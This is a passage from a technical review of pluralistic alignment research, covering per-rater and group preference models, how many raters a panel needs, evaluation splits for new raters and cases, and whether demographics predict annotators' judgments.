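Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned each volunteer's weights from their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was the same answer rewritten to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

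This result is encouraging because the shared functions came entirely from simulated raters. But without a pooled baseline, it's unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation, since the rewriting may have made changes most people would like. Showing volunteers some answers tailored to another person would help separate the two effects.

The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for human raters who were not in the training data. PRISM has about 640 such raters and Reddit TL;DR has 20. Each new TL;DR rater supplied 50 comparisons for fitting, while Bose and colleagues had about four per rater on PRISM.

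| Dataset | Results from | Pooled | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per training rater | Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 66.2 | – |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per training rater | Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per training rater | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | – |
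| TL;DR, 150 pairs per training rater | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

On PRISM, LoRe beats the pooled model by ten points in one paper and loses to it by one in the other, although the two experiments have nearly the same design. Neither paper explains the difference. A ten-point gain from about four comparisons per person would be surprising, because so few answers reveal little about the weights. Ryan and colleagues also found that a pooled model beat two personalised methods on PRISM, so it's safer to expect a small gain until someone reproduces the large one.

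When Bose and colleagues used 150 pairs per training rater instead of 100 on TL;DR, the pooled model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5. Much of LoRe's original lead may therefore have arisen because the pooled model had too little data.

Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model in all three settings, but only by 0.7 to 1.3 points when built on the same starting reward model as the others. A newer starting model added as much as 0.6 points. The learned starting weights seem to account for the lead. When Cai and colleagues fitted each rater's weights independently instead, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model.

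More comparisons from a new rater improved every method that could adapt. LoRe improved noticeably only when it had many comparisons, while Meta Reward Modeling had its clearest advantage when there were very few. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites a study by Rezk and colleagues in which pooled models often matched or beat personalised ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

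### Raters whom the model predicts worst

A small average gain could still matter if it went to people whose preferences a pooled model predicts poorly. Cai and colleagues therefore ranked the new PRISM raters by accuracy and calculated average accuracy separately for the lowest groups.

| Version of Meta Reward Modeling | All raters | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 53.2 | 43.9 | 37.9 |
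| Without extra emphasis on hard raters | 64.5 | 52.7 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 36.1 |

The full method does best in every column, but its advantage is no larger for the worst-served raters than for everyone else. The extra emphasis on hard raters adds less than a point.

Luck could produce an accuracy of 37.9% even if the model doesn't get anyone's values backwards. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting any choice by any rater, and each rater had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth of raters would still average about 37%, because accuracy would vary between raters by chance. To find out whether the model fails certain people, a researcher should identify the worst-served raters with one set of comparisons and measure the model's accuracy for them on another.

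Luck matters much less on TL;DR, where each rater has nearly 1,900 test comparisons. Meta Reward Modeling also did better than the other methods for the worst-served raters there, but there were only 40 raters, all judging summaries, so the worst 10% is four people.

### Shared functions that people can describe

Knowing what a model's shared functions measure would help if the model is going to represent people on a jury. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 each function's highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and it generated labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The labels resembled some of the traits the researchers had given their simulated raters.

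Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, try to make the functions easier to describe during training. Their model has several reward functions, called experts, and a router that looks at the prompt and decides how much weight each expert gets. It trains on ordinary comparisons without rater identities. With the usual training objective, the router spreads the weight almost evenly and the experts behave alike. Wang and colleagues add three penalties:

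- A sparsity penalty pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt.
- A balance penalty keeps it from using the same few experts for every prompt.
- A diversity penalty discourages experts from favouring the same answers by similar margins.

They tested the method on a dataset of Reddit posts about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without giving the model the topic labels. On average, 84.8% of the posts for which an expert received the most weight came from a single topic, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. The penalties reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a model with one reward function.

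The experts mostly specialise by type of request. In a larger dataset, one handled competition mathematics and another requests for help with harmful or illegal activities. This makes the model easier to inspect, but a jury organiser would learn more from functions that distinguish people who answer the same moral question differently.

Wang and colleagues personalise the model by adjusting only the router and keeping the experts fixed. They tested this on seven attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, that can change which of two answers is better. With 50 comparisons per attribute, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. Without the penalties, it rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. A model with a single reward function scored 45.2%.

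The pooled baseline looks weak here mainly because it usually ranks the preferred answer lower on five of the attributes. Reversing its choices on those five would raise its average to 72.6%, slightly above the sparse experts. A single function with a weight that can be negative might therefore do about as well on this test, if the 50 comparisons were enough to set the sign correctly.

The attributes are also not people, and adaptation improved the sparse model by only 2.5 points on simulated raters from the dataset that Bose and colleagues used. The versions without the penalties lost almost a point, so sparse experts do seem easier to recombine.

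### How many raters to recruit

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that helps with planning a panel. It covers the difference between a model's average loss on the collected comparisons and its average loss over the whole population. With $m$ randomly chosen raters and $n$ comparisons from each, the difference is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

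with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first of these terms, so some error remains however long each person works. More raters reduce the whole bound towards zero.

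The table applies the formula to the budget of about 36,000 judgments, with $\delta = 0.05$ and invented variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 350 | 0.041 |
| 180 | 200 | 0.028 |
| 1,800 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 36,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

The last row has the lowest bound, but one comparison can't determine a person's weights. To cover new raters, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, so each person must also supply comparisons for the fitting. Their experiments used 10 to 50 of these. A panel of 1,800 people with 20 or more comparisons each is therefore more realistic.

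This differs from the earlier suggestion of 200 judgments from each of 180 people, which came from experiments on predicting raters already in the training data. Collecting more judgments from each rater is more useful if the same panel will fill the jury. But if the jury will include people recruited later, the developer needs more raters so that the shared functions suit the wider population.

### Why the raters must differ

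Adding raters or comparisons doesn't help distinguish the functions if all the raters weight them in the same way. Suppose that everyone in the panel has weights of (0.5, 0.5). Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two functions. Training could add any amount to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_2$ without changing the predictions for the panel, but the predictions for a new rater with weights of (0.2, 0.8) would change.

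Kang gives a precise condition for avoiding the problem. The raters' weights, taken together, must cover every direction in which a change to the shared functions could alter somebody's best answer. Differences that never change the best answer don't matter. A simpler condition that guarantees this is that the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i w_i^{\top}$$

has full rank, where $w_i$ is the list of weights of rater $i$ and $N$ is the number of raters. In other words, no combination of the functions is invisible to everyone. With two functions, this means that the determinant isn't zero. If everyone has weights of (0.5, 0.5), then

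$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det G = 0.$$

If half the panel has weights of (0.2, 0.8) and half has (0.7, 0.3), then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.265 & 0.185 \\ 0.185 & 0.365 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det G = 0.0625.$$

Kang's theorem concerns a system that repeatedly offers answers to raters and learns from their choices. The system's regret is the reward raters lose when its top answer isn't the best one for them. If the panel meets the diversity condition, a simple learning method's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the panel fails the condition, the worst-case regret of every method in a broad class keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

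The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared functions, and that each rater's best answer beats the second best by at least a fixed margin. The margin assumption is doubtful in value-laden cases where a person finds two answers almost equally good. Kang tested the theory only in simulations, including one in which ten raters learned over 400,000 rounds, so a developer can't use it to work out how many judgments to buy.

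The full-rank condition gives some guidance on whom to recruit. To meet it, a panel needs at least $K$ people with different weights, and in practice many more, because noisy choices can hide small differences. Demographic quotas help only if they bring in people who weight the functions differently. In a pilot, a developer could have a varied group judge the same contested pairs, estimate each person's weights, and check whether some combination of functions matters about equally to everyone. If so, the next recruits should be people who are likely to disagree about how much that combination matters.

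The shared functions can capture only considerations that matter to someone in the pilot. If no pilot rater cares whether an answer respects a certain religious rule, their comparisons provide no signal for learning a function that detects this. Even if a new rater who cares about the rule supplies hundreds of comparisons, no weighting of the existing functions will represent that concern. The developer would have to retrain the shared functions on comparisons from people who share it.

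## Adapting a preference model to a group

Sometimes a developer has no record of individual raters. A survey organisation may publish only the share of a country or age group that gave each answer, for example that 50% are "very concerned" about climate change, 30% "somewhat", 15% "not very" and 5% "not at all". A model can learn to predict these shares for questions the group hasn't answered. The shares are the right target when the developer wants to estimate how much of a population would object to a chatbot's answer, rather than who would object.

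The data need to include enough people in each group, but they don't need to show which answers came from the same person. With 30 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The developer also has to decide whose answers count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate decision from how a model should respond to disagreement.

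Predicting a group's most common answer is a different task from predicting the distribution of its answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested a method that combines language models trained on different communities' texts. It got the most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a prompted model, but its predicted distributions were further from the real ones than a uniform distribution was.

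### How Group Preference Optimization works

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (GPO) that adapts to a new group from a few of its answers. Training works as follows:

1. A language model converts each question, together with one of its answer options, into a list of numbers. A question with four options gives four lists.
2. GPO attaches the group's share for that option to each list.
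3. It picks a training group and randomly divides the group's questions into context, where the shares are visible, and targets, where a zero replaces each share. All the options of a question stay together, because shares add up to 1 and three of them would reveal the fourth.
4. A small, separate transformer predicts the hidden shares from the context.
5. Training adjusts the transformer to make the true shares more probable, then repeats the process with another group and another random division.

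If $x_i$ is the list for one question and option, $y_i^g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose it, and $m$ is the number of context items, training maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_i,\, x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}^g\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights and $n$ is the total number of items. Because the group and the context keep changing, the transformer has to learn how answers to some questions predict answers to others. A new group then needs only examples and no further training. A softmax turns the transformer's outputs for each question into shares.

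Transformers use attention to combine information from different items, and a mask blocks some items from attending to others. In GPO, context items attend to one another, and each target attends to the context but not to other targets, so adding a target question doesn't change the predictions for the others.

Ordinary transformers also use position encodings, which mark where each item stands in a sequence. Survey answers have no meaningful order, so GPO leaves these encodings out, and shuffling the examples makes no difference. If answers and their shares were separate items, the transformer would need positions to match them, so GPO joins each answer and its share into one item. These changes raised the match with real distributions by 0.02 to 0.04 over a standard transformer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

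GPO is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt that are compared with each other, rather than a group of people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies GRPO to treat diverse preferences more equitably. Group Robust Preference Optimization is also abbreviated GRPO, but it does concern groups of people.

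### Tests on opinion surveys

Zhao, Dang and Grover used 500 contentious questions answered by 22 US demographic groups, and 2,554 questions answered in 14 countries. For the US data, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true answer distributions, which is how far, on average, probability must move along the answer scale to turn one into the other. If the true shares for four ordered options are 50, 30, 15 and 5%, and the model predicts 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the distance is 0.25 steps out of a possible 3, so the alignment score is $1 - 0.25/3 \approx 0.92$. The options in the country data often have no natural order, so they used a measure that ignores order.

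The researchers trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the others. Each test group supplied 15 examples when the embeddings came from Alpaca 7B and 20 when they came from Llama 2 13B. On average, GPO beat the next best method by 7.1% on the US groups and 8.4% on the countries. The next best method was usually a language model fine-tuned to use a group's examples in its prompt, which took about 4.7 times as long as GPO to train on the country data.

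Separate reward models for each group did worse than fine-tuning the language model to imitate each group's answers, perhaps because they overfitted the few examples they had. The comparison with GPO was uneven because GPO had also trained on other groups' answers to the same questions, so it could learn how people usually answer each one and make small adjustments. The researchers didn't compare GPO with simply predicting the training groups' average answer, which would have shown how much the examples contributed.

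The US groups also overlap, since one respondent can count as a woman, a Democrat and a Protestant. A group left out of training may therefore share many members with groups that were included. The country groups don't overlap in this way, so their results are better evidence that GPO can adapt to new groups, although training still included the same questions.

In a test on individuals, GPO received 12 of a person's 30 survey answers and predicted the other 18. It was consistently more accurate than the alternatives across 15 topics, with 100 people per topic. All these tests used multiple-choice surveys in English and language models from 2023. Zhao, Dang and Grover described how GPO could select longer chatbot answers but did not test this use.

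### Naming the group instead of giving examples

Adding a description of the group to GPO's input lowered its scores, probably because its small transformer has no background knowledge about groups. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning the language model itself. They gave it a group's label and a question, and trained its probability for each option to match the share of the group's survey respondents who chose it. The training data covered 3,229 questions and 22 US groups.

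The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for Llama 3 70B on questions not used in training. Lower is better. The last row compares the survey results with a resample of the human respondents, which gives a realistic lower limit.

| Prediction | Pew opinion polls | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
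| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The General Social Survey comes from a different organisation than the training data, so the improvement isn't limited to one pollster's style of question. Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were missing from training. For age groups, none of which were in the training data, fine-tuning the smaller Llama 2 7B closed 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the lower limit, compared with 46.7% for the 22 training groups.

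However, age bands are common in ordinary text, and a group that people rarely write about may be harder to predict from its name. *PHORECAST* (2025), which covers responses to public-health outreach, reports that free-text answers from Asian participants, who were underrepresented in the study, remained difficult to imitate.

### Results with free-text answers

Ryan and colleagues tested GPO on chatbot conversations, treating each person as a group. It correctly predicted 54–58% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 55–56% on PRISM. A pooled reward model scored 68–71% on Chatbot Arena and 62–64% on PRISM. The pooled model trained on more data, as in the comparison with VPL and PAL, but GPO's results were still close to chance. So its success on surveys doesn't show that it can predict preferences between chatbot answers.

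Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, had more success with separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM. They started with a general "global" reward model and removed most of the pairs on which it already agreed with a country's raters. They then weighted the others by

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(y^-))/\beta},\, 1\right),$$

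where $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's reward. With $\beta = 1$, a choice that the global model opposes by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.61, and one that it opposes by 3 gets 0.05. The reasoning is that small disagreements reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

On new raters from the same countries, the global model correctly predicted 58.6% of choices on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the full method raised it to 63.4%. But some of the gain may have come from training on PRISM conversations in general. To check this, the researchers could have trained one model on data from all seven countries, or tested each country's model on raters from other countries.

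The country models also predicted only 28.7% of the choices on which a country differed from the global model. Oh and colleagues warn that a high score on these choices could mean that a model is biased. But a developer who wants a country's views on a jury would care about these choices most, and the weighting trains the model to give less importance to the strongest disagreements.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether adaptation was specific to the group. They rewrote survey questions as chat queries with free-text replies, then trained four language models separately for each of 13 US groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the best method increased how often a model's replies favoured its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%. Replies from models trained for other groups favoured that answer 28.0% of the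 time.

Training improved the models' match with every group, but it also widened the gaps between groups. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. Training also changed how readily the models agreed with users, and this change differed by group, even when the prompts contained no demographic information. The study scored only each group's most common answer, so it doesn't show whether the models captured disagreement within a group.

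### Learning the strength of a preference

The share of a group that chooses an answer shows how strongly the group leans towards it, but a single choice doesn't. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied how this affects models that, like GPO, adapt from examples. They proved that a simplified transformer can get the preferences of some new types of people wrong even with unlimited choices. The transformer averages the choices, then applies a fixed linear formula, which can't correct for the way the probability of choosing the preferred answer levels off as the preference grows stronger. The proof doesn't rule out methods such as logistic regression, which can recover the strength of a preference from enough inconsistent choices.

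Their remedy is to record response times. In the model of decision-making that they use, people choose faster when they have a strong preference. If choices count as 1 or −1, then

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}.$$

When the reward gap doubles from 4 to 8, the chance of choosing the preferred answer rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average response time halves.

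Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people's choices between foods. With 16 examples from a new type of person, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times would probably be harder to use with chatbot answers, because a long answer takes more time to read regardless of how strongly the reader feels about it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Declared groups may not match the real divisions in a panel. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) instead infers groups from the raters' choices. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, and retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters. It repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

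The chatbot then trains to maximise the reward of whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to averaging the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights.

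To show why a single reward model isn't enough, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one on two groups of simulated raters with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy for the minority fell below chance once the majority was twice as large. In the same experiment, a chatbot trained with the worst-group objective beat the original chatbot 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mixture scored 55.1% and 45.1%, but the worst-group chatbot seems to have been trained on an even split of raters. A single-reward chatbot trained on an even split scored 56.0% and 52.0%, and with only 50 test prompts, the difference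 between it and the worst-group chatbot could be chance. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find real groups.

The objective also has a problem with scale. Suppose one group's rewards for two answers are 2 and 0, and another group's are 0 and 2. Giving each answer half the time gives both groups an average reward of 1, the best possible result for the worst-off group. Adding 10 to all of the first group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it makes the second group always look worse off, so the chatbot gives only the answer that group prefers. Converting the rewards to average win rates first, as VPL does, would prevent this.

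Another risk is that a group with a badly fitted reward model could control the training. Adaptive weighting is a milder alternative that gives more influence to groups with low past rewards without ignoring the rest. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed a version that Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed further. The weight of group $g$ is

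$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_{k})/0.1}},$$

where $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past rewards. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

The rewards measure how closely a chatbot's predicted survey shares match those of each group. The target shares come from *PluralLLM* (2025), a version of GPO that trains without collecting every group's data in one place. Compared with averaging the rewards, adaptive weighting improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28%. It also usually gave a higher average than the worst-group objective. The exception was the smallest chatbot on the US data, where adaptive weighting averaged 0.780 and the worst-group objective averaged 0.823.

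Srewa and colleagues also used PluralLLM's predictions as the correct answers when testing the chatbots. The scores therefore measure agreement with a model of each group, and any mistakes in that model would go unnoticed. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and they leave long-form answers to future work.

### Why a group's average may not describe its members

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about their group. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate how acceptable a chatbot's answer is, from 1 to 5.

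| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised group | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3 |
| Lukewarm group | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

A model that predicts only the mean gives both groups a 3. Its average error per person is 0.2 points for the lukewarm group and 1.9 points for the polarised group, where nobody gave a 3. A reward model for a country or an inferred group has the same weakness.

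Predicting the whole distribution solves this part of the problem. A model that predicted the lukewarm distribution for the polarised group would get the mean exactly right, but its alignment score would be only 0.575.

Even perfectly accurate distributions of a group's responses don't show which responses came from the same person. Suppose half of a group approves of answer A and half approves of answer B. Every member might approve of exactly one, so that offering both answers gives everyone something they like. But the same shares would result if half the members approved of both and the rest approved of neither, and then offering both would still leave half the group with nothing they like.

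If a developer filled a group's reserved seats on a virtual jury by drawing each juror's answers independently from the predicted shares, a juror's views on one case would have no connection to their views on the next.

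## Testing predictions on new cases and new raters

A per-rater model's score is hard to interpret unless we know which judgments were left out of its training data. The panel's judgments form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each case. Researchers can hide scattered cells, whole columns (new cases) or whole rows (new raters), then have the model predict them. A model that does well on scattered cells may still fail on a whole row, because it has no judgments from that rater to learn from.

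### Four tests of increasing difficulty

| Test | What the model has seen | Claim that success supports | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Other judgments by this rater, and other people's judgments of this case | The model can complete a panel's missing judgments | The case's average score, adjusted for how strict the rater is |
| Case split | Other judgments by this rater, but nobody's judgment of this case | The model can predict these panelists on new content | A pooled model, adjusted for how strict the rater is |
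| Rater split with examples | A handful of judgments by this rater, who is absent from training | A new person can join the panel after a short questionnaire | A pooled model, adjusted using the same handful |
| Rater split with attributes only | The rater's age, gender and so on | The model can predict people who have judged nothing | A pooled model, and the same model with attributes shuffled between raters |

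A model can fill in missing ratings without using the text of the case. One of the baselines in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) takes only a code for each rater and a code for each item as input. It can learn that one rater is lenient and that one item offends most people, but it has no information about a new comment.

The right test depends on who will sit on the jury. If the jurors will be the panelists themselves, a case split is enough, and the LeWiDi competition used one. If people will join later, the developer needs a rater split with examples. The evidence from such splits is mixed, as the conflicting results for LoRe on PRISM show. A developer who wants to claim what older women would think, without any judgments from those women, needs a rater split with attributes only.

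Tests on new raters often reuse the training cases. The model may then have learned from the training raters how a case usually scores, which makes the test easier than it looks. The strictest version keeps both the test raters and the test cases out of training. New topics make any of these tests harder except gap-filling, because a new comment about a familiar subject is much closer to the training data than a comment about an unfamiliar one.

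### How much a rater's strictness explains

The simplest baseline always guesses the most frequent label in the whole dataset. A per-rater model can beat it without using the content of the comments. Suppose a lenient rater calls 10% of comments toxic and a strict rater calls 60% toxic. Always guessing "not toxic" is right 90% of the time for the lenient rater and 40% for the strict one, or 65% on average. Guessing each rater's own most frequent label is right 90% and 60% of the time, or 75% on average. The ten-point gain comes entirely from identifying which rater is strict.

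For scores, the equivalent baseline takes a pooled model's prediction and adds the rater's usual difference from the panel average. If the pooled model predicts 3.0 for a comment and the rater usually scores 0.4 below the panel average, the baseline predicts 2.6. A per-rater model that can't beat this baseline has learned how strict each rater is, but not which comments each rater objects to. Strictness is still worth modelling because it can change a jury's verdict, but a developer can model it with one number per rater.

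### Rater identity compared with demographics

Orlikowski and colleagues ran both a case split and a rater split on the five datasets they combined in 2025, which cover intimacy, sentiment, offensiveness, politeness and chatbot safety. Altogether, 2,614 raters in the United States gave 147,297 judgments of 21,632 texts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular person gave. They compared four inputs:

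- the text alone
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text with a numerical code that identifies the rater
- the text with both the attributes and the code

They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and compared average macro F1.

In the case split, adding attributes to the text improved the predictions in all five tasks. Adding the code improved them much more, and adding attributes as well made no substantial difference. In the rater split, no addition improved on the text alone by more than a negligible amount. Attributes could have helped there if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to judge, but the code couldn't have, because the new raters' codes weren't in the training data.

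To find out why attributes helped in one split and not in the other, the researchers separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while many other combinations belonged to one person. Attributes helped most for the unique raters and gave no consistent benefit for the common ones. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individuals. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles may also have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. A case split can make a model appear to have learned how groups judge when it has mostly learned how individual raters judge.

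The code also improved predictions of how ratings would spread across the scale, especially for texts on which raters disagreed, which is encouraging for virtual juries made up of known panelists. However, the researchers didn't compare the code with a simple adjustment for strictness, so part of its benefit may come from capturing how strict each rater is. The statistics for their safety splits also list 123 raters, which suggests that the experiments included the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for carelessness, and a code would greatly improve predictions for anyone who always gave the same answer.

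The result for new raters rules out a large benefit from attributes, but the test could have missed a small one. The thirty seeds show how much the score varies between training runs, but the uncertainty about new people depends on how many are tested. The test sets for the rater splits contained between 25 people (safety) and 297 (sentiment). If the benefit of attributes varied between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 25 people would have a standard error of 1 point.

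### Two conflicting results from the same toxicity data

Two papers from 2023 used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, and came to opposite conclusions about demographics. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, started from the multi-task model, which has a separate output head for each rater. They added a layer for each demographic group, such as an age band, between the shared encoder and the heads. As a control, they also trained versions with raters assigned to groups at random. Each added layer has about 590,000 parameters, so they needed the control to tell whether any improvement came from the demographics or from the larger model.

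They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people and tested on new comments. The table gives macro F1 for some of the groups.

| Raters | Individual heads only | With group layers | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The models did better than always guessing "toxic", which would score about 40 to 45 for these groups. But no difference between the three versions was statistically significant for any group, including those defined by education and sexual orientation.

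In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) instead put a written description of each rater in front of the comment. The description could include demographics, such as race, religion and politics, and answers to a survey about life online. The survey asked, for instance, which kinds of site people used, whether toxic comments had targeted them, and whether they thought such comments were a problem. The table gives the average error in predicting ratings from 0 to 4, again on new comments.

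| Information added to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Rater code | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and code | 0.85 |
| Demographics, code and survey answers | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

So demographics helped and identity did not, the reverse of what Orlikowski and colleagues later found with Llama 3.

Different baselines explain part of the conflict. In their 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues measured what demographics add to a model that already has each rater's own labels, while Fleisig and colleagues measured what they add to a model with no information about the rater. Group membership can help predict a new rater's judgments and still add nothing once we have seen some of that rater's labels.

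The rest has to do with the rater codes, which Fleisig and colleagues had to create because the dataset had none. They gave one code to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers, and more than 91% of these sets belonged to only one person. The code and the full description determine each other, so they contain the same information. The difference between an error of 0.92 and one of 0.69 therefore depends on what the model could do with each format, not on whether demographics reveal more about people than their identity does. A language model can't use a code until it has seen enough of that rater's labels, and these raters gave only about 20 each. A written description lets the model apply what it has learned from people with similar answers. With codes and demographics, jury learning, which learns a vector for each rater, had an error of 0.61 on this dataset, compared with 0.80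 for the written format.

Every description was nearly unique and the test raters had appeared in training, so the model may also have used the descriptions to recognise individuals. But recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Fleisig and colleagues got the same error of 0.79 from only three facts: the rater's race, the social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. An average of 31 people shared each combination, although the numbers were very uneven. Attitudes to the task may be more informative than demographics. Xu and Jurgens cite similar evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does.

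The measurements also seem noisy. Adding only the rater's gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, and so did adding only political leaning. A model can learn to ignore useless information, so this rise of 0.12 suggests that training went less well. The rise is also larger than the 0.09 improvement from full demographics. The clearest way to settle the question would be to repeat the experiment with a rater split, the same written descriptions and several training runs.

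### Demographics and the average of a group

As with the survey personas that Jia and colleagues tested, demographics may help with a group's average judgment even when they hardly help with its members. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by splitting the expected squared error for the average of $n$ people into two parts:

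$$\text{expected error} = \text{model error} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variation between people that demographics can't explain. Suppose it is 0.20, and that adding demographics reduces the model error from 0.03 to 0.02. For a single person, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.22, or about 4%. For the average of 30 people, it falls from 0.037 to 0.027, or 27%. The model error falls by 0.01 in both cases, but this is a larger share of the total for the group because averaging removes much of the variation between people.

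Their data fit this account. Across three datasets of offensiveness and safety judgments, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. When the researchers gave language models a rater's profile and had them reason about its effect, balanced accuracy for individuals rose only from 0.587 to 0.588, but the squared error in predicting the whole panel's average fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

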